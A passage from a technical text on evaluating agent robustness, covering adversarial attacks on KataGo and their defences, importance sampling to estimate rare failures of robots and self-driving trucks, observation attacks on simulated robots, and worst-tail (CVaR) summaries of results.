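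The defence also weakened the runner's ordinary play. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. Mixing in games against the normal blocker mostly prevented this, but that blocker still won 57% of games, about 10 percentage points more than before the retraining. An evaluator should therefore measure a defended agent's ordinary play as well as its resistance to attack.

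As a milder defence, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

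KataGo's developer had predicted something like this, writing as lightvector in the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that an early patched network had improved mainly in positions a few moves before the capture. That knowledge takes many rounds of training to spread back to earlier positions. Until then, an attacker can win by making the capture inevitable before KataGo can detect the danger.

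Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later KataGo networks. The original adversary's win rate had fallen to 0%, and retraining raised it to 92%. Their summary gives the 92% without saying how much KataGo searched, which makes a large difference. The table shows their results at stated settings, with each adversary's total training compute as a share of the victim's:

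| KataGo network | Attack | Training compute | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

The win rates against the May 2024 network are higher, even though KataGo had by then trained on positions from both attacks on the December network. Tseng and colleagues used a different adversary, so the higher rates don't show that the defence had become weaker.

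In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. It then needs to capture one stone back, but can't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the cyclic weakness. The network's predictions in these positions didn't change when the developer switched the repetition rule, which suggests the network had never learned that the rule could matter there.

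### Starting from several points

The gift attack also shows why one adversary isn't enough. Tseng and colleagues found it by taking an early checkpoint of the strongest cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and training that checkpoint against the new network instead of retraining the final adversary.

The starting point matters because, as the developer commented, cyclic positions vary in many ways, such as the size of the ring, the liberties of each group and whether the stones inside it can survive. Training is likely to lead each adversary to one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and then gives it little incentive to find others. A defence against that adversary may leave the other flaws in place.

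Evaluators should train several adversaries, starting some from random parameters, some from early checkpoints and some from the best existing attack. Starting from an existing attack quickly shows whether a patch also stops close variants of that attack. Training from random parameters takes longer but is more likely to find a different kind of attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to use up the supply of attacks. They began with the original KataGo network and cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps for nine rounds:

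1. Train the victim, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, until its win rate against the adversary stops rising.
2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its budget.

Each defence worked against the attack it had trained on. With 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous adversary. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries. But it was still vulnerable to the adversary from the ninth round and to two new ones that Tseng and colleagues trained separately:

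| Adversary | Starting point | Training compute, as a share of the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | Eighth-round adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| New adversary A | Early checkpoint without the cyclic attack | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| New adversary B | Original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, but failed at high visits |

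Someone who trained only the new adversaries could have concluded that the victim was nearly safe at 4,096 visits, even though the ninth-round adversary won most of its games at that setting.

Results from the earlier rounds could have been similarly misleading. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did fairly poorly against the victims they trained to beat, so the defence would have looked successful if the project had ended after any of those rounds. But the ninth-round adversary could beat every victim in the series, including those three, even when the victims searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, and that their victims were no more robust than the final one.

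Stalls like these are a reason to make several attempts before trusting a defence. If one attempt in three stalls, as in this series, a single failed attack is weak evidence that the victim is safe. Three independent attempts would all stall only about 4% of the time ($1/3^3$). But attempts that share a starting point or training method aren't independent, so the chance that all three stall could be much higher. A cross-play matrix of every saved adversary and victim also helps, as it did for the wind-farm controllers, because a later adversary may beat a victim that had seemed safe.

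The defence also made the victim a worse player. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of games against the final victim, more than the ninth-round adversary did. The original KataGo won by playing better Go, while the adversary won by capturing rings of stones, which an amateur could easily have prevented. A win rate alone therefore can't show whether an opponent has found a special weakness.

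### Changing the network

KataGo, Leela Zero and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks all seem to have used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might judge a group by passing counts of its liberties from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases but could fail when the stones form a ring, and rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn a better method. The developer was more than 70% confident that the network type and the scarce data together were the main cause of the losses.

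Tseng and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training a program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant points on the board. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the team estimates it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. A retrained cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits.

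So convolutional networks can't be the whole cause, though the type of network may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that included transformer layers, after training both on human games. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions where a ring had already formed. The adversary won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

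The mixed network clearly handles these positions better. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary, and retraining defeated KataGo's patches. Their result is comparable to KataGo's success against the old adversary in 2023, before anyone had attacked the patched version.

According to KataGo's training site, the main run began switching to transformers in August 2026, and the new networks are stronger than all the earlier ones. The attacks described here used networks from May 2024 or before, so their win rates don't apply to the current program. KataGo's own ratings don't show whether the new networks resist these attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. The vision transformer's defeats are a good reason to attack the new networks before assuming that they are safer.

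### Training against a population

If the type of network isn't the main cause, self-play may be. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program whose only opponent evaluates positions exactly as it does rarely explores unusual ones, so training never corrects its errors in evaluating rings.

One possible remedy is to train against a population, a varied and growing group of opponents. Gleave and colleagues suggest adding new agents continually and giving each one enough training time against a fixed opponent to find a deep weakness. In the nine rounds in Go, each adversary descended from the last, which may be why they all used some form of cyclic attack.

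Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both consider population methods promising, but neither group tested them. The main obstacle is compute. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences, and training several different adversaries in each round would multiply the compute spent on attacks. Evaluators should also test a population-trained agent against adversaries from outside the population, because its members may all miss the same weakness.

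### Reporting the cost of an attack

An attack's win rate depends on how much compute went into training the adversary and how much the victim searches. Plotting the win rate against both is more informative than reporting a single number.

The defence made the victim harder to attack, but only when the victim had time to search. After about 500 GPU-days of training, new adversary A was winning more than 60% of games against the nine-round victim at 256 visits. It reached this point sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the original KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, its win rate stalled at only 4%, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to win at high search too.

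More search improves almost any Go program, so a fall in the adversary's win rate as the victim searches more doesn't necessarily show that the victim is correcting its weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the victim plays a copy of itself, with the victim's visits increasing and the copy's staying fixed. If the victim's win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary than against the copy, search is helping less with this weakness than with ordinary play. None of the defended victims did well by this standard against the strongest adversaries.

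The evaluator should also report compute in absolute units, because a percentage depends on what is counted as training compute. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues estimated 10%. Both papers reported 2,223 GPU-days for the adversary but used different estimates for KataGo.

The compute counted for the attack on the vision transformer depends heavily on the starting point. Including the original adversary it built on, the attack took 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% of the victim's 563. The retraining alone took about 409, or 73%. The full figure applies to an attacker who starts from nothing, but someone who can download the original adversary needs only the retraining. Neither figure is small, so this experiment shows that the weakness exists in a different kind of network, but not that finding it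 there takes little compute.

These compute figures are upper limits on what an attack requires. If one method reaches an 81% win rate in 1,401 GPU-days, a better method might need far less. A result such as "no adversary won more than 5% of games after 2,000 GPU-days, from three starting points" is useful, but it doesn't prove that 3,000 GPU-days would also fail.

### How far the Go results apply to other agents

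In some ways, a Go agent should be easy to defend. The adversary can only make legal moves, and the victim is far better than any human and has trained against an opponent that was trying to win. Tseng and colleagues argue that if defences fail even in Go, they will probably be harder to build for agents in more open settings.

These results are a good reason not to treat high average skill as evidence of safety, but we can't tell from them how common such weaknesses are. The Go programs all learned in broadly the same way, so their failures are not fully independent cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Chess is a partial counterexample, because the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained could not beat their later agents, though it may have needed a better curriculum.

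Evidence from other games suggests that the problem isn't limited to Go. The robots were weaker agents doing a very different kind of task, and the poker programs that lost heavily to local best response had learned by other methods. An evaluator can't predict from these cases whether a particular trading or driving agent has a similar weakness, but they are a good reason to test for one.

A real attacker may also have less access than Wang and colleagues, who could run unlimited games against a frozen copy of KataGo and consult its network at every step. A company that keeps its agent on its own servers can limit the number of attempts and look for suspicious patterns. This makes an attack harder but may not prevent it, because an attacker can train on a similar public agent and transfer what works, as the Go expert did against Leela Zero.

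A company could also let its agent keep learning after release, so that it adapts to attackers. Tests on a frozen copy would then go out of date, so the evaluator would have to repeat them on new checkpoints. The updates could introduce new weaknesses or make the agent forget how to handle old attacks.

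## Searching for disturbances and situations that cause failure

A walking robot or a self-driving truck may have no opponent, but a hard push, a difficult slope or a faulty sensor can still make it fail. An evaluator can search for failures by varying the starting situation, the physical forces on the agent, or its observations. This search looks for the worst conditions for one particular agent, unlike a test on randomly drawn new levels. The evaluator needs to state a limit on these variations, because almost any robot will fall if the push is hard enough.

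### How little a clean record proves

An agent that fails in one episode out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance ($0.9999^{1000}$) of completing 1,000 random test episodes without a failure.

An evaluator who sees 1,000 clean tests can work out which failure rates are still plausible. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately $3/n$:

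| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

So 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate 30 times this agent's true one. Even more tests are needed when a single failure would do great harm. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. To show with 95% confidence that its car has fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without one.

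### Learning from weaker checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

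A network can't learn to predict failures from an agent that almost never fails. The team therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker:

1. Collect the starting conditions and outcomes of training episodes, leaving out the earliest ones, when the agent failed very often.
2. Train a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and, where it varied, the amount of random exploration.
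3. Draw a large batch of random starting conditions (1,000 for the car, 10,000 for the humanoid) and predict the chance of failure for each. This takes far less time than running the agent.
4. Run the final agent from the condition with the highest prediction. Repeat with new batches until it fails.

The table shows how many episodes it took on average to find a failure, for the median of five agents:

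| Task | Random tests | Guided tests | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, it was 61 times faster.

A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. On the humanoid task, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found no failures for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle those starting poses but still fell from others.

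### Correcting the failure rate

Guided tests make failures look much more common than they are. To correct for this, the evaluator gives each test a weight, a technique known as importance sampling:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often its starting condition $x_i$ occurs in ordinary use, and $q(x_i)$ is how often the evaluator chooses it.

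Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard, the agent fails in 1% of those, and it never fails in the rest. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests, half of them starting from hard conditions, will see about five failures. Each failure has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate is $5 \times 0.02/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 50 times too high.

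Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate of the failure rate comes from testing each condition in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two conditions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause failure, that one should be tested 10 times as often. To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the guided method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every common kind of failure.

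The method also helped choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints from humanoid training. Random tests couldn't rank 36 of them, because those 36 never failed. The guided estimates led to a checkpoint more than three times as reliable. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice.

### When the predictor overlooks a failure

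Suppose the agent in the example also fails every time in a situation that makes up one in 10,000 starts. Its true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. If the predictor rates this situation as safe, the evaluator might choose it only once in 100,000 tests. A set of 1,000 tests will then miss it 99% of the time, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In the other 1% of cases, one failure with a weight of 10 will push the estimate above 1%, about 50 times the true rate.

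*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how often a language model will fail on a given prompt. The estimate can collapse even when the guided search produces many more failures than random sampling, so finding many failures doesn't show that the search has covered them all.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests if they produce at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But the method still relies on the final agent failing in ways related to how its earlier checkpoints failed, and both sets of tests could miss a new kind of failure that is also rare.

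Uneven weights also reduce the information in a set of tests. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, estimates how many equally weighted tests would be as informative. For nine tests with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 9, it is 3.6.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used weighted tests on a simulated four-legged robot and on a real arm that picked up a banana. The simulated robot's original policy had a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000. The arm's estimated failure rates were 3.7% with the new method and 8.5% with the main comparison, but its 50 trials had an effective sample size of about 12, which is far too small to tell those rates apart.

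### Likely and unlikely failures of a truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in a commercial program for self-driving trucks. The program plans its route with rules and optimisation rather than a learned policy, but the search treats it as a black box, so the same search could test a learned policy. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position.

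The team based the size of these errors on a safety requirement, not on measurements of a particular sensor. The errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead. Any sensor that meets the requirement should be at least this accurate. Because the limit is a probability distribution, large errors are possible but very unlikely.

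| Method | Episodes | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | 300 | 94.6% |
| Generative model trained on the most dangerous errors | 300 | 3.1% |

The last two percentages are not crash rates for the truck, because both methods choose errors that cause collisions. The adversary's error sequences were far less probable than the generative model's, which were about as likely as ordinary noise. The adversary's reward favoured likely errors, but it still kept repeating one improbable pattern. The generative model's nine collisions are probably more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

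Even likely errors can cause a failure that the agent could not have avoided. In four of those nine collisions, avoiding the car would have required harder braking than the truck could manage. The other five were planning failures. An evaluator can rule out some unavoidable failures in advance by choosing starting conditions that a competent agent can survive. Uesato and colleagues, for example, took their humanoid's starting poses from episodes in which another trained agent had stayed upright.

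### Pushing the robot and changing the ground

In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested simulated robots against physical disturbances in two ways. They first varied properties such as mass and friction over a fixed range, with no adversary, and averaged the returns. Then they froze each policy and trained a new adversary to apply forces to parts of the robot's body, up to a fixed maximum. On a hopping task, their method averaged a return of 97 against the new adversaries, while four earlier methods averaged between 9 and 15. This second test left out the standard algorithm that trains without an adversary, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helped.

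*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that even small disturbances, in a well-designed sequence, could make state-of-the-art controllers for four-legged robots fail. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) instead searches for a varied set of difficult terrains, so the search is less likely to keep finding the same weakness, as the truck's adversary did.

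### Small errors in what the agent observes

An observation attack changes the agent's sensor readings but not the environment. Usually, each reading may change by at most a fixed amount, $\epsilon$, at every step.

Random errors within this limit are a weak test because they partly cancel out. If the steering error at each step is randomly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, the total after 100 steps is typically about $10\epsilon$ in size. An adversary that always steers in the same direction produces a total of $100\epsilon$. It can also choose when to introduce errors and distort several readings at once.

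Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, compared attacks with the same limit on simulated robots. The table shows average returns:

| Robot | No attack | Random errors | One-step attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 804 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −2,580 |

The one-step attack changes the agent's current action as much as it can, while the learned adversary plans ahead and can lead the agent into a position from which it will fall later. An evaluator who tried only random errors on the Ant robot would have concluded that sensor errors hardly matter. The learned adversary had access to the agent's network, which an outside attacker may not have, but another learned adversary without that access still cut the Ant's return to −872.

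The limit on sensor error should match a fault that could really happen. If a program rescales its readings so that each has a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 0.075 means 1.5 degrees for a joint angle whose standard deviation is 20 degrees. An engineer can compare that with the sensor's specification. The test should also limit how fast the error can change, since a drifting sensor doesn't jump from one extreme to the other.

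In Quick and colleagues' study of wind-farm controllers, the adversary could shift the wind direction by up to 10 degrees and the wind speed by up to 4 metres per second, but could change each shift by no more than a tenth of its maximum at each 10-second step. Under the worst attack, a controller trained with random errors of up to the same size produced 39% less power than turbines that made no steering adjustments, while the best controller trained against adversaries produced 7.9% more than those turbines.

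These limits may let the adversary do more than an ordinary fault would. The simulated wind blew at only 6 to 7 metres per second, so the adversary could distort the wind-speed reading by more than half, and it could coordinate errors across all the sensors. A hacker could plausibly do this, but several sensors failing independently would be much less likely to. The farm also had only two turbines, and Quick and colleagues warn that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results.

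### Testing each agent against 2,328 attackers

An agent can appear robust because the attack was badly tuned. In the study by Sun and colleagues, an Ant agent trained to resist attacks earned an average reward of 3,765 against the strongest earlier attack and 220 against the study's new attack, with the same limit on the size of the perturbations.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tried to reduce this problem by using far more attackers. They tested agents on three simulated robots against three kinds of learned attack:

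| Attack | What it learns | Attackers per agent |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | Which wrong action to push the agent towards | 1,296 |
| SA-RL | How to change the observations directly | 600 |
| Robust SARSA | Which actions lead to low returns | 432 |

Most of these attackers differ in settings such as the learning rate. To check whether the best settings transfer between agents, the team trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and picked the strongest 5% for each. The six lists overlapped little, so settings that work well against one agent often fail against another. Reusing old settings can therefore overstate a new agent's robustness, just as reusing an old adversary did with KataGo.

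Testing the six methods this thoroughly took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot, not counting training. Andam and colleagues also tried choosing up to 56 settings at random for one attack. As the number of settings grew, the results came close to those of the full search, but random choice never found a stronger attack.

A check that takes less compute is to repeat the attack with a larger limit on the errors. Every error allowed before is still allowed, so the strongest possible attack can't get weaker. If the agent's return clearly rises, the search is failing to find that attack.

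### Averaging the worst outcomes

With thousands of results for each agent, the evaluator has to decide how to summarise them. Andam and colleagues show that the mean and median can rank an agent first even though a few attacks ruin it. They recommend also averaging the worst results, as Chan and colleagues did with a policy's worst episodes. This worst-tail average is usually called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest of $n$ returns, $R_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, then

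$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes to include. Suppose two agents each face ten attackers:

- Agent A: 100, 800, 850, 900, 900, 950, 950, 1,000, 1,000, 1,050
- Agent B: 500, 520, 540, 600, 650, 700, 700, 750, 800, 840

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 850 | 660 |
| Average of the worst 30% | 583 | 520 |
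| Average of the worst 20% | 450 | 510 |
| Single worst | 100 | 500 |

For $\alpha = 0.2$, the calculation for A is $(100 + 800)/2 = 450$. A is better on the first two measures and B on the last two, so the evaluator should choose $\alpha$ before seeing the results. The ranking also depended on the measure for the Walker2d robot, where Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, did better than SA-Reg on the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse on larger shares.

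The single worst result is the closest of these measures to the worst-case return, and adding weak attackers can't raise it. But it comes from one attacker, so chance can affect it a lot if that attacker played only a few episodes. The worst-tail average is steadier, but it depends on which attackers are in the pool. If the evaluator adds ten attackers that barely affect A, the worst 20% contains four results instead of two, and A's worst-tail average rises from 450 to 663.

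Unlike the other two measures, an estimated failure rate weights each condition by how often it occurs in use. If the disturbance that reduces A to 100 happens by chance once in a million episodes, A may well be the better choice, unless someone can cause the disturbance at will.

### What robustness costs

Advis uses the same kind of weighting as the failure-rate estimates, but during training. It takes ordinary episodes and reweights them to estimate the return if sensor errors had pushed the agent towards bad actions. SA-Reg instead trains the policy to change its actions as little as possible when its observations change slightly. A third method, WocaR-RL, trains an extra network to predict worst-case returns. The table shows their returns without an attack and under the strongest attack found:

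| Method | HalfCheetah: none | HalfCheetah: worst | Hopper: none | Hopper: worst | Walker2d: none | Walker2d: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, but the lowest ordinary return of these three methods. The worst-case figures are uncertain, since each method had only three training seeds and the results on Walker2d varied widely. Andam and colleagues chose each method's final settings using the same attacks they reported results for, which probably inflates the scores. They wrote their own versions of the rival methods, so the original programs might do better or worse.

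Advis's advantage over SA-Reg also depended on the size of the errors. Against Robust SARSA attacks on Hopper, Advis scored 2,006 to SA-Reg's 1,366 when errors were limited to 0.05, but only 1,116 to 1,079 when the limit was 0.1. An evaluator should therefore test several limits, including some slightly above the expected fault.

Whether the lost performance is worth it depends partly on how often attacks happen. On Hopper, Advis scores 955 points less than SA-Reg in each ordinary episode and 441 more in each episode under the worst attack, so its average return is higher only if more than 68% of episodes are under attack. The threshold is 46% on Walker2d and 28% on HalfCheetah. These thresholds are based only on return, so if a fall could destroy the robot or injure someone, the more robust policy might be the better choice even where attacks are rare.
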